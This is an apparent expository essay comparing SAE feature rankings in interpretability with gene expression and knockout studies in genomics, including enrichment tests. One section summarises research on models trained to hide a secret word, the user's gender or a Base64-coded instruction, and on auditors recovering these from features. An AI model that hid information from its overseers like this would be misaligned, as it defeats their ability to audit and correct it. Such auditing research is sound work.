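Rarity weighting can greatly improve SAE activations as a description of what a text is about. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used activations to match equivalent items written in different systems, such as the same theorem in the proof languages Lean and Metamath. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first. The weight raised the score from 0.095 to 0.661 for theorems and from 0.404 to 0.754 for Chinese terms and their English counterparts, but only from 0.449 to 0.464 for computer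 programs. Applying the same weight to a random dictionary gave 0.146 on the theorems, so the weight needs meaningful features. These tests only measure matching, and a feature can help to match two theorems without affecting anything the model writes.

The rarity weight can also push down features that do affect the output. A feature that fires on half of all tokens gets only a tenth of the weight of one that fires on one token in a thousand. Sun and colleagues found common features along directions that the model's final matrix maps almost to zero. Ablating one pair of them made the model's next-token predictions more certain. This effect shrank when they held the final normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the pair works by changing the scale of the whole activity vector. An auditor who wanted to know why a model sounded overconfident might need these features.

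### The same problem in RNA sequencing

Biologists ran into a related problem when they compared the activity of genes. RNA sequencing estimates how active each gene is by reading fragments of RNA from a sample and counting how many come from each gene. The number of fragments read depends on the sequencing run, not on how much RNA the cells made, so each count is in effect a share of a fixed total. Robinson and Oshlack (2010), in *A scaling normalization method for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data*, describe the expected count for gene $g$ in sample $k$ as

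$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{gk}] = \frac{\mu_{gk}\,L_g}{S_k}\,N_k, \qquad S_k = \sum_g \mu_{gk}\,L_g$$

Here $\mu_{gk}$ is the number of RNA copies of the gene, $L_g$ is its length, $N_k$ is the number of fragments read and $S_k$ is the sample's total RNA output. The researcher knows $N_k$ but not $S_k$. If one gene becomes much more active, $S_k$ rises and every other gene's count falls, even though their activity hasn't changed.

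Suppose two samples each contain five genes of equal length, and the machine reads 1,000 fragments from each sample. In the first sample, every gene has 100 RNA copies and gets 200 reads. In the second, one gene has 600 copies and the others still have 100, for a total of 1,000. That gene now gets 600 reads and the others get 100 each. The activity of the four unchanged genes appears to have halved, and the sixfold rise looks like a threefold one.

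Robinson and Oshlack correct for this with the trimmed mean of M-values, where $M$ is the base-2 logarithm of a gene's share in the second sample divided by its share in the first. In the example, $M$ is 1.58 for the active gene and −1 for each of the others. Dropping the highest and lowest values leaves three values of −1, so the mean is −1 and the correction factor is $2^{-1} = 0.5$. Dividing the second sample's counts by 0.5 gives 200 for each unchanged gene and 1,200 for the active one, which restores the true sixfold rise. An ordinary mean would include the 1.58 and give a factor of 0.72, so the unchanged genes would still look 30% less active. The full method also trims genes with extreme overall activity and gives more weight to genes with more reads.

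The correction made a large difference to a real comparison of liver and kidney. A group of genes that are very active in liver took up much of the sequencing there, so most other genes looked more active in kidney. When counts were scaled only by the total number of reads, 77% of the genes that differed significantly were higher in kidney. Using the trimmed mean reduced this to 53% and removed more than 30% of the genes on the original list. Robinson and Oshlack also checked 545 "housekeeping" genes, which cells need for basic upkeep and should differ little between tissues. The number that differed significantly fell only from 421 to 357, but the split between the two tissues became much more even.

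The method assumes that most genes haven't changed. In simulations it still worked when up to about 30% of genes changed in the same direction. *Normalization of RNA-Seq data using adaptive trimmed mean with multi-reference* (Singh, Kirtipal and colleagues, 2024) still lists it among the most popular methods, but criticizes its trimming cutoffs as rules of thumb.

In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ features with the highest raw scores stay active on each token, which may distort a contrast in a similar way. This is an inference from the TopK rule, not a published finding. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the highest raw scores are 9, 8 and 5 on one token and 9, 8, 7 and 5 on another. If the same feature scores 5 on both tokens, its activation is 5 on the first and 0 on the second. A contrast between the two would count it as changed, although its raw score is the same.

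The RNA correction wouldn't fix this. In RNA sequencing, the readings for all the unchanged genes shrink by the same factor, so multiplying by one number restores them. TopK leaves the surviving activations as they were and sets the rest to zero, and no scaling factor can recover a value from zero. An auditor would have to compare the raw scores or replace TopK with a fixed threshold for each feature. The problem should mostly affect features near the cutoff, so it probably distorts the lower part of a list more than the top.

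### A rarity-weighted list in an audit

Cywiński and colleagues tested whether a rarity-weighted list helps an auditor discover what a model is hiding. They trained three families of models to keep secrets. The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. The second, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, obeys an instruction in the prompt that is written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, but never reveals the instruction.

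For each family, the researchers chose the tokens where the secret seemed most likely to show up. For the secret word, they used the markers that open the model's reply; for gender, first-person pronouns in the user's question; and for the hidden instruction, the coded text itself. They ranked features by the rarity-weighted score and kept the top 50 for the word, 200 for gender and 5 for the instruction. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one prompt and reply, and either written descriptions of the listed features or the tokens closest to each feature's vector.

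The control used the features from the original model, before it had learned any secret. For the word and the gender, the figures below are the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the figure is GPT-4's rating, out of 100, of how similar the best guess was to the true instruction.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
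|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| With feature descriptions | 62.4 | 85.4 | 19.9 |
| With feature tokens | 84.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| With descriptions from the original model | 19.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| With tokens from the original model | 8.9 | 42.4 | 14.2 |

The lists improved the auditor's results in five of the six cases, sometimes by a lot. Lists from the original model, used as a control, never helped and usually made the auditor worse, probably because a small model is easily misled by irrelevant information. A plausible list of features was therefore not enough to help, and the useful information came from what the model had learned in training.

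The researchers then used prompts that asked for the secret outright, which the models usually refused to answer. The lists still helped a lot with gender (from 50.5% to 87.0% with descriptions) and the hidden instruction (from 13.4 to 42.5 with tokens), but the auditor's success with the secret word stayed below 3%. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the word, in which case no ranking of its active features could reveal it. The best prompting-only methods did better than the SAE lists on gender and the hidden instruction.

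The benchmark doesn't include a list ranked by activation alone, so it is unclear how much the rarity weight contributed. Giving the auditor the tokens closest to the model's raw activity, which doesn't require the dictionary, worked about as well for the secret word (85.1%) and better for the instruction (48.8).

More importantly, guessing a secret correctly from a model's features shows that they carry information about the secret, but not that they cause the model's behaviour. One of the training questions for the gender models was about how much iron the user should eat. A feature could give the auditor the right answer by revealing that the model takes the user for a woman, while other features determined the advice about iron. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what a model is hiding, but it does matter to one who wants to explain or change the advice.

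### When a top-ranked feature has the wrong label

A baseline supplies the $\bar{a}_i$ in the attribution formula but not the sensitivity $g_i$. The steering-grid study used steering to test how models respond to features that rank high by contrast. It asked three small chat models open-ended questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and each tended to fall back on a narrow vocabulary, which in Qwen3-1.7B was philosophical. The study ranked features by comparing their activations on answers that used this vocabulary with their activations on answers that didn't and on practical tasks such as recipes.

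In Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the feature ranked first by comparison with a baseline had real control over the model's vocabulary. Subtracting Qwen's top feature from its activations cut the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 93% to 9%. Adding it put such words into 53–73% of answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, depending on the task. Subtracting the top feature also reduced the model's typical vocabulary from 100% to 17% in Gemma and from 97% to 40% in Llama. However, the edits were large, up to about 60% of the length of the activation vector in Qwen.

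The labels were less reliable. The top Gemma feature fires most strongly when the model says that it is only an AI and compares itself with humans. Subtracting it at moderate strength reduced disclaimers from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, but the larger change was that the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6% without steering. The text remained about as varied as normal, so this wasn't a sign that the model was breaking down. The label accurately described when the feature fires, but an auditor relying on it would have expected only the drop in disclaimers.

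A similar feature in Qwen also has a label about AI disclaimers, and both adding and subtracting it made disclaimers less common. Disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers without steering, 3.1% at the strongest subtraction and none at the strongest addition. At a moderate addition, the model's answers became contemplative and philosophical. This case is weaker because only 12 of the 96 answers in that condition were free of heavy repetition.

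Nobody knows how common such mismatches are. The researchers screened all 50 top-ranked Qwen features for a coherent switch from one style to another, and the only candidate produced repeated words separated by commas. They don't treat this as evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style.

### Features for reasoning, or for the words that go with it?

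A large, consistent difference from the baseline may still reflect something other than the behaviour of interest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that fire more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Reasoning text also contains more phrases like "wait" and "let's break down", so a feature for those phrases would stand out just as clearly as a feature for reasoning.

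They give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour the phrases. In their simplified model, the activity vector on a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue word that all the texts share, and $g$ is a random vector spread over $m$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the varied part's squared length that the SAE recovers is, on average, at most

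$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this limit is 48% when the reasoning varies along 16 directions and 1.4% when it varies along 100. A cue word with $a = 1$ keeps 75% of its strength in both cases. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every activation, so it removes proportionally more from many weak activations than from a single strong one. The proof assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how real SAEs learn, so it motivates the experiments but can't replace them.

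Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took every feature's highest activation on each passage, ranked the features by Cohen's $d$ and kept the top 100. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of these features, depending on the combination.

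That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and counts each feature by its strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. The share of features with large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, ranged from 23% to 66% across the paper's 14 main combinations. These features responded to a few words with no reasoning around them.

Next, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. The model generated hypotheses about what each feature detected and looked for evidence that it wasn't detecting reasoning. In up to ten rounds per feature, it wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they would barely activate it. The model classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to planning phrases such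 as "I need to figure out" or to formal openings such as "We are given".

This test is very demanding, because a feature that tracked reasoning in most natural text could still fail if a determined adversary found a few exceptions. It is unclear how many features for other abstract concepts would pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features, none of which would pass alone. Their results are good evidence against treating a high-ranking feature as "the reasoning feature", but weaker evidence that the lists contain nothing related to reasoning.

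Both tests examined what makes a feature fire. The paper's only test of effects on behaviour is a small steering experiment with the top three features from one list. The researchers added each feature to Gemma 3 12B at twice its highest activation and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Feature added | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
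| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but two of the three features lowered accuracy sharply. Both took it below 25%, the score expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The drop doesn't show that the model uses these features to reason. A random direction of the same length might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and without that comparison the experiment is little evidence about these particular features.

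A better contrast set could remove some of the word features. If the ordinary text contained "wait" and "let's break down" at the same rate, features for those phrases would cancel out, as syntax features do. But a researcher would have to know in advance which phrases to match, and Ma and colleagues found them only by investigating the features one at a time.

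## What did genomics find when it compared gene expression with gene function?

Biologists have long made lists of genes that resemble an auditor's list of features, and they have tested those lists across whole genomes. A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, which serves as the template for a protein. The amount of RNA is the gene's expression. Researchers often measure expression under two conditions and assume that the genes whose expression rises in the second condition help the cell cope with it. Their list of these genes is the counterpart of an activation-difference ranking. Normalising the RNA counts makes the list more accurate, but it can't show whether the cell needs the genes on it.

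The genetic counterpart of ablation is a knockout, in which researchers delete or disrupt a gene and measure how well the mutant grows. Biologists call a strain's growth relative to other strains its fitness. If losing a gene lowers fitness in some condition, the gene matters for growth in that condition.

### Yeast

Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002), in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, deleted 96% of baker's yeast genes, one per strain. Nearly a fifth of the deleted genes were essential even in a nutrient-rich medium, which left 4,757 viable mutants lacking both copies of a gene. Each strain carried short DNA sequences as a bar code, so the researchers could grow all the strains in one flask and use the bar codes to see which had become scarcer after 5 and 15 generations.

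The researchers expected that a gene whose expression rose significantly in a condition would also be needed for optimal growth there. Earlier studies had measured expression in four of the same conditions. The middle column below gives the precision of each list of genes whose expression rose. The last column gives the number of sensitive mutants divided by 4,757, where the paper reports that number.

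| Condition | Rising genes needed for optimal growth | All tested genes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Galactose as the sugar | under 7% | not given |
| Alkaline medium (pH 8) | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| High salt | 0.88% | 1.3% |
| High sorbitol | 0.34% | not given |

In salt and in alkaline medium, picking genes at random would have found the genes that yeast needed about as well as picking genes whose expression rose. This comparison is rough, because the collection may have had no mutants for some of the genes whose expression rose. For example, it had none for the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell, and the genes for these pumps could well have been both more expressed and needed in salt. The expression lists also missed many of the genes that yeast needed, because their expression had not changed significantly.

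Gene expression and function matched best in galactose, where six genes were both more highly expressed and needed. Five of the six belong to the well-known pathway for using galactose.

The percentages depend on the researchers' cutoffs for significance. Berkeley Lab's *Analysis Procedure*, which documents the study's methods, reports that a rank test found no correlation between expression and fitness among the significant genes. It also says that the cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary and that part of the data might still show a correlation.

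Tai, Snoek and colleagues (2007), in *Correlation between transcript profiles and fitness of deletion mutants*, looked more closely at growth without oxygen. Earlier work had found 65 yeast genes with higher expression in that condition, whichever nutrient was scarce. A separate screen had found 24 genes that yeast needs to grow without oxygen but not with it. None of the 24 was among the 65. The expression list was therefore useless for finding those genes, but it may have been no worse than chance, because a random list of 65 genes, about 1% of the genome, would include only 0.25 of the 24 on average.

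A gene can also help a cell grow without being essential. To test for this, Tai and colleagues took 27 strains, each missing a gene whose expression rises without oxygen, and grew them without oxygen for nine days in competition with a reference strain. Five did significantly worse, with fitness 20–60% below the reference strain's. None of the 27 did significantly worse when oxygen was present, so the five effects were specific to growth without oxygen.

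The hit rate was 19% (5 of 27), but this isn't an estimate for the full list of 65. The researchers had left out most genes with a known role in growth without oxygen, which probably lowered the rate. They had also left out most members of large gene families, where knocking out a single gene often has no detectable effect, and this probably raised it. They couldn't reliably detect fitness losses below 20%, and they didn't test a comparison group of genes with unchanged expression.

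### Bacteria

The yeast studies took their expression data from earlier experiments. Price, Deutschbauer and colleagues measured expression and fitness at the same time, in 15 conditions, for 3,247 genes of *Shewanella oneidensis* (*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria*, 2013). They compared growth on lactate with growth in each of the other 14 conditions. If expression rose when a gene became more important, changes in expression would correlate strongly and negatively with changes in the mutant's fitness. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.11, so changes in expression accounted for at most about 2% of the variance in fitness changes.

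In every comparison, at least 60% of the genes whose expression changed fourfold or more had little effect on fitness in either condition. Conversely, 12 of 22 genes that mattered only when copper was present had lower expression with copper than without it. Measuring expression at several points during growth never gave a correlation with fitness stronger than −0.25.

Price and colleagues also used a larger set of fitness experiments, in which 24% of the genes were harmful in at least one condition, meaning that the bacteria grew better without them. In the matched conditions, expression showed no significant tendency to fall when a gene was harmful.

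Later studies also found little relationship between gene expression and gene function in more natural settings. *Requirements for Pseudomonas aeruginosa Acute Burn and Chronic Surgical Wound Infection* (2014) reports no correlation between the two in infected mouse wounds. In *Bile acid fitness determinants of a Bacteroides fragilis isolate* (2023), most genes whose expression changed in response to a bile acid had neutral or modest effects on fitness in its presence.

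### Near misses in the network

Gene expression matches gene function more closely when a gene's neighbours are also considered. Jensen, Zhu and van Opijnen (2016), in *Network analysis links genome-wide phenotypic and transcriptional stress responses*, moved three strains of *Streptococcus pneumoniae* from a rich medium to two poorer ones. On average, 226 genes changed in expression and 41 in fitness, but few genes changed in both.

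The pathway that makes the amino acid tryptophan is an example of this pattern. Its first steps also help make two other amino acids, and then it branches. When the researchers removed tryptophan from the medium, fitness changed for genes before the branch, while expression changed for genes after it.

Jensen and colleagues then built a map of the bacterium's chemical reactions and paired each gene that had changed in expression or fitness with the nearest gene that had changed in the other. Pairing raised the share of points on their plot with the expected combination of higher expression and lower fitness from 33% to 59%. In 80% of the pairs, the genes were at most two reactions apart. Some of this closeness is expected, because expression changes were over five times as common as fitness changes, so there was often one nearby. But the closest pairs also had the largest changes, which is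 harder to explain by the number of expression changes alone.

The journal version, *Antibiotics Disrupt Coordination between Transcriptional and Phenotypic Stress Responses in Pathogenic Bacteria* (2017), found that transcriptional and phenotypic changes were linked in the network when nutrients ran short, but did not match in location or size under antibiotics. Biologists can therefore use genes whose expression rises to find important neighbours under some stresses but not others.

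Comparing whole pathways can also help. In *Mapping the Transcriptional and Fitness Landscapes of a Pathogenic E. coli Strain* (2020), expression and fitness correlated poorly for individual genes under acid stress. Among pathways that stood out in both kinds of data, the two agreed almost twice as often as they disagreed.

### High expression and rising expression

These comparisons all concern changes in expression, but the level of expression is a much better guide to which genes matter. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* (Price, Wetmore and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much of each protein *E. coli* makes while growing on glucose. Genes that affected growth accounted for a median of 205 parts per million of the cell's protein production, compared with 13 for genes with no measurable effect. Nearly all the genes that affected growth were above 10 parts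 per million.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well ranking genes by expression level would find those that affect growth. The 630 genes that affected growth (25 of them by slowing it) had a median level of 205 parts per million, so about 315 were above that. Another 287 genes were above 200 but had no measurable effect. A list of every gene above about 200 parts per million would therefore have a precision of roughly 52% and a recall of about 50%, compared with a precision of about 18% for random selection. These estimates exclude some 500 genes whose effect was unclear.

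Much of the cell's protein also comes from genes that benefit it. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of production, or about 22% after correcting for genes with backups. Many of the proteins in that 22% help *E. coli* in other conditions, and the researchers estimate that at least 13% of all its protein is "on standby" in case conditions change.

Jensen and colleagues saw the same pattern in *S. pneumoniae* but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Most of the important genes were highly expressed, but they were a minority of the highly expressed genes, so Jensen and colleagues considered expression level a poor predictor of importance. Both conclusions are fair, because a list of highly expressed genes can include many of the important ones and still consist mostly of unimportant ones.

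Expression level probably predicts which genes are needed better than change in expression does because it picks up genes that are needed in almost any condition. Cells make a lot of these genes' proteins all the time. Jensen and colleagues analysed 234 earlier expression experiments and found that essential genes varied less in expression than other genes. Subtracting expression in one condition from expression in another therefore removes many of the genes that make the level informative.

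Suppose gene A has an expression level of 1,000 in both conditions, and the cell always needs it. Gene B rises from 10 to 80, but the cell never needs it. Gene C stays at 200, and the cell needs it only in the second condition. A ranking by level puts A first, and a ranking by change puts B first. Neither puts C first, although C is the gene that explains how the cell copes with the second condition.

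Ranking features by activation strength is like ranking genes by expression level, so the list may include many features that matter for almost any text. An auditor who subtracts a baseline to remove them is trying to find the features that matter for a particular text. That is harder, and gene expression data has done poorly at the equivalent task.

### Why genes rise when they aren't needed

Price and colleagues (2013) argue that most bacterial genes are under indirect control, responding to signals unrelated to the genes' functions. Only about 4% of a typical bacterium's proteins are predicted to regulate genes, so each regulator has to control many genes. The expression of some genes simply follows the growth rate. Such a signal may coincide with a need for the gene in the wild but not in the laboratory. For instance, *Shewanella* increases expression of genes for taking in protein fragments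 when it is given only single amino acids, possibly because it can't distinguish between the two.

The exceptions fit this explanation. Of 60 *Shewanella* genes with a known role whose expression closely tracked their importance, 31 are involved in making amino acids. A shortage of an amino acid is a direct sign that the cell needs the genes for making it.

Redundancy is another cause. Of the proteins that *E. coli* makes without any measurable benefit, the two most abundant are both pores in its outer membrane, and either can probably stand in for the other. Similarly, removing one of two enzymes that neutralise a toxic form of oxygen does little, but a strain without both can't grow in air on glucose. Redundancy doesn't explain everything, though. In *Shewanella*, expression tracked fitness no better for genes without a close relative in the genome than for genes with one. Redundancy also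 can't explain why the bacteria grow better without some genes.

Control after transcription, the step that makes RNA, mainly explains why a list of genes whose expression rises misses important genes. A cell can change how much protein it makes from the same amount of RNA, or how active that protein is. *Transcriptomic and Phenomic Investigations Reveal Elements in Biofilm Repression and Formation* (2022) gives this as a reason why expression data missed some key genes for biofilms in a photosynthetic bacterium. In that study, follow-up tests confirmed a larger share of the candidates from a knockout screen than from expression data. Jensen and colleagues doubt that such control affects enough genes to explain their own results.

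A large disturbance can change the expression of many genes without those changes serving a function. In *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses* (2020), Liu, Liu and colleagues deleted HAP4, a yeast gene that regulates other genes involved in energy production, and the expression of 195 genes changed. Of these, 65 clustered in related processes that fit HAP4's known role, while the other 130 were scattered across unrelated ones. The two groups had changed by similar amounts, so ranking the 195 genes by size of change would not have separated them.

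Liu and colleagues then checked whether the same changes appeared in other genetic backgrounds. When they crossed two yeast strains, the presence or absence of HAP4 significantly affected 17 of the 65 clustered genes (26%) but one of the 130 scattered ones. In a related yeast species, deleting HAP4 reproduced 28% of the clustered changes and 5% of the scattered ones. They conclude that the scattered changes are mostly accidental responses that evolution never shaped, and that biologists shouldn't treat them as part of the gene's function. The two groups of genes were similarly important for growth.

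HAP4 isn't unusual. *Suboptimal Global Transcriptional Response Increases the Harmful Effects of Loss-of-Function Mutations* (Kovacs, Farkas and colleagues, 2020) analysed gene expression in 1,500 yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Fifteen shared patterns accounted for 58% of the variation, and deleting unrelated genes could produce the same pattern. The largest was a general signature of slow growth. The mutants grew better when the researchers restored the expression of genes whose expression had fallen, which showed that some of these changes harmed the cells.

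### How well does the comparison with features hold?

No study cited here tests whether results about genes apply to SAE features, so the comparison must rest on how the two systems work. A gene's control region determines when the cell expresses it, and its protein carries out its function. The control region corresponds to a feature's encoder vector, and the protein to its decoder vector. Ranking genes by expression or features by activation strength reflects the control region or encoder, but a biologist or auditor wants to know what the protein or decoder does. Indirect control of genes resembles the mismatch that Liu and Deng measured between encoder and decoder vectors.

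Redundancy also occurs in SAEs, which often split a concept across several features. Feature rankings also need a base rate for comparison, as the gene list did. Its precision of 3% was low, but the base rate of 2.7% shows that it was barely better than a random selection.

Yeast has the same genes whichever laboratory studies it, but an SAE's features are learned, and a larger dictionary or another training run can divide the model's activity differently. If one dictionary has a single feature for a concept and another has five, ablating one feature removes the whole concept in the first case and perhaps a fifth of it in the second. The number of causal features on a list therefore depends partly on the SAE. Researchers also have no map of features like the one Jensen and colleagues used to find important neighbours, so they have to work out from the model itself which features influence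 which.

Knockouts are also harder to make than ablations. Each yeast mutant took laboratory work, whereas zeroing a feature takes one run of the model and leaves no lasting change. But once the yeast collection existed, biologists could test thousands of strains, each missing a different gene, in a single flask. An auditor has to test features in separate runs and so still depends on a shortlist.

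A gene knockout also disturbs the system for longer than an ablation does. The cell and its descendants live without the gene for generations and adjust the expression of many other genes, as they did after the loss of HAP4. During an ablation, the model's weights stay fixed, and only the later computation in that run can respond. That computation can still compensate, as the work on self-repair showed, but an ablation should cause fewer unrelated changes than a knockout. Researchers can also replace a feature's value with its value on another prompt, whereas most of the genetic evidence here comes from knockouts, which are the equivalent of zero ablation.

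Evolution gives more reason to expect highly expressed genes to matter than SAE training gives to expect strongly active features to matter. Making a useless protein slows a bacterium's growth by roughly one to two times that protein's share of the cell's total protein, according to laboratory measurements that Price and colleagues cite in their 2016 study. Natural selection therefore works against wasteful expression, though plenty remains. Standard SAE training also penalises activity, but it balances that penalty only against reconstruction accuracy, so it can keep a feature that helps reconstruct part of the vector that no later layer uses.

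RNA has no effect on growth until the cell turns it into a working protein, so gene expression is at least one step away from any effect. An active feature, by contrast, already contributes a vector to the reconstruction of the model's activity. Features have no exact counterpart to control after transcription, although differences in how later layers respond to that vector can have a similar result.

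The outcomes also differ. Fitness covers everything that affects growth, so it is closer to the total change in a model's output than to one behaviour. The fairly good result for expression level in *E. coli* is therefore most relevant to tests like that of Kaneko and colleagues, which counted any shift in the next-token probabilities. An auditor investigating why a model gave bad medical advice has a narrower question, closer to asking which genes yeast needs to grow on galactose. Even in that case, more than nine in ten of the genes whose expression rose were not needed for optimal growth, although they included five from the right pathway.

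## What can an enrichment test say about a list of top features?

Biologists use enrichment tests to find categories of genes, such as those for copying DNA, that appear on a list more often than chance would explain. An auditor could run the same kind of test on feature labels. If six of the 100 most active features on a transcript have labels about deception, the test gives the probability that a random list of 100 features would include at least six. A low probability suggests that the theme isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't show that those features influenced what the model wrote.

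### Counting labels

The most common enrichment test, for over-representation, needs four counts. $N$ is the number of features that could have reached the list, $K$ is how many of those have the label, $n$ is the length of the list, and $k$ is how many features on the list have the label. If the list were a random draw, the probability of finding at least $k$ would be

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

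This is the hypergeometric test, also called the one-sided Fisher's exact test.

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, 200 of them have the label "deception", and 6 of the 200 are in the top 100. A random list of 100 would include 1.2 on average, and the probability of 6 or more is 0.0014. But suppose that only 2,000 features ever fire on this kind of text, and that 100 of those have the label. The other 14,384 could not have made the list, so they don't belong in the comparison. A random 100 of the 2,000 would include 5 on average, and the probability of 6 or more is 0.38, so the same list is no longer evidence of enrichment.

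The $N$ features are the background set, and gene studies often use the wrong one or don't report it. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, checked 186 articles and found that only 8 of 197 over-representation analyses described an appropriate background. Most of the others didn't define one, so a few may have used a suitable background without reporting it. They also reanalysed seven RNA-sequencing datasets, in which only about 38% of known genes were detectable. The categories that were significant against all known genes were, on average, only 44% similar to those that were significant against the detectable genes.

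A wrong background can hide real categories as well as create false ones. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* describes a test of the same 729 genes against four backgrounds, in which the wrong backgrounds did both. The categories also have to be restricted to genes in the background. *paraORA*, a recent program for these tests, removes all other genes from every category before counting. In the example, this step lowers $K$ from 200 to 100.

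Choosing a background is probably harder for features than for genes. An auditor has to decide which texts count as similar and how strongly a feature must fire to be included. Even within the 2,000 features, one that fires on most tokens is far more likely to reach the top 100 than one that fires rarely, but the hypergeometric test gives them equal chances.

### Using the whole ranking

Over-representation tests also depend on where the auditor cuts the list. Gene set enrichment analysis avoids a cutoff by using every gene. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, rank genes by the correlation $r_j$ between each gene's expression and the difference between two groups of samples. They then go down the ranking and keep a running sum, which rises at each gene in the category $S$ and falls at each gene outside it. After $i$ genes it is

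$$R(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \le i,\; j \in S} |r_j|}{\sum_{j \in S} |r_j|} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of the first } i \text{ genes outside } S}{N - |S|}$$

The enrichment score is the value of $R$ furthest from zero. For example, suppose ten features have scores from 10 down to 1, and a category's three members are in places 1, 3 and 8. Their scores are 10, 8 and 3, which add up to 21. The running sum rises to 0.48 at the first feature, falls to 0.33 at the second and reaches 0.71 at the third. This is its furthest point from zero, so the enrichment score is 0.71. The members up to that point, in places 1 and 3, are the "leading edge", the part of the category that accounts for the score.

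Subramanian and colleagues test whether a score is unusually high by shuffling the samples' group labels 1,000 times and recomputing the ranking and the score each time. They then adjust the scores for the size of each category and estimate the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the categories they report. They accept a rate of up to 25% because they aim to generate hypotheses.

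Gene set enrichment analysis can detect small changes that many genes share. In muscle from people with diabetes, genes for one part of energy production were only about 20% less active on average. The false discovery rate for this group of genes was 4% with gene set enrichment analysis and 50% with an over-representation test. The method might also help when SAE training has split a concept across many features that each shift a little.

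Categories can also be more reproducible than individual genes. In two lung cancer studies, the lists of the 100 genes most strongly associated with poor survival shared only 12 genes, but about half of the significant categories appeared in both. If features behave the same way, an auditor comparing two dictionaries might find more overlap in themes than in individual features.

Readers can still misinterpret why a category is enriched. When Subramanian and colleagues compared two kinds of leukaemia, they found five chromosome regions enriched in one of them. They could link four to known sites of chromosome damage or rearrangement. The fifth contains over 100 antibody genes that are active almost exclusively in the family of blood cells in which that leukaemia arises, so its enrichment reflected the cell type rather than an abnormality. Deception features could similarly be enriched on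 a transcript that only discusses deception.

Silent features cause trouble here too, by inflating the enrichment score. Suppose an auditor ranks all 16,384 features from the earlier example by activation on one transcript, and all 2,000 that can fire on such text do so. By the 2,000th place, the running sum has gained everything it can from the deception features and lost only 1,900/16,184, or 0.12, for the other features that fired. The enrichment score is therefore at least 0.88, whatever the order of the firing features. The auditor would have to drop the silent features or compare the score with those from other transcripts.

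### When features fire together

The hypergeometric test assumes that features reach the list independently. If the six deception features are near-duplicates that always fire together, the auditor has made one finding, not six. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, measured the effect of such correlation by simulating 100 categories of 100 genes each. They divided 20 simulated people into two groups at random, so no gene truly differed between the groups, and varied the correlation between genes in the same category. They then counted how often the hypergeometric test gave a significant result for a category.

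| Correlation within a category | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 9.7% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a result that should occur at most once in 1,000 tests occurred about 49 times.

Goeman and Bühlmann trace the problem to the test's use of genes, rather than people, as its sample. Its probability describes a repeat of the experiment with new genes and the same people, but biologists want to know what would happen with new people. The test can produce a tiny probability from a single pair of biological samples, and the developers of one such method claimed that it could give statistically meaningful results without replication. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that such a result provides no information about the next pair.

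An auditor with a single transcript is in the same position. Even with the right background and independent features, a low probability would apply only to that transcript. The deception features might not be prominent the next time the model behaves the same way.

Shuffling the samples, as Subramanian and colleagues do, is better. An auditor could collect transcripts with and without the behaviour, shuffle the labels many times, rebuild the top 100 each time and count the deception features in it. This accounts for correlations between features, because features that fire together still do so in every shuffle. It also accounts for the background, because features that never fire never reach the list.

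The auditor also has to decide which null hypothesis to test. Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish two:

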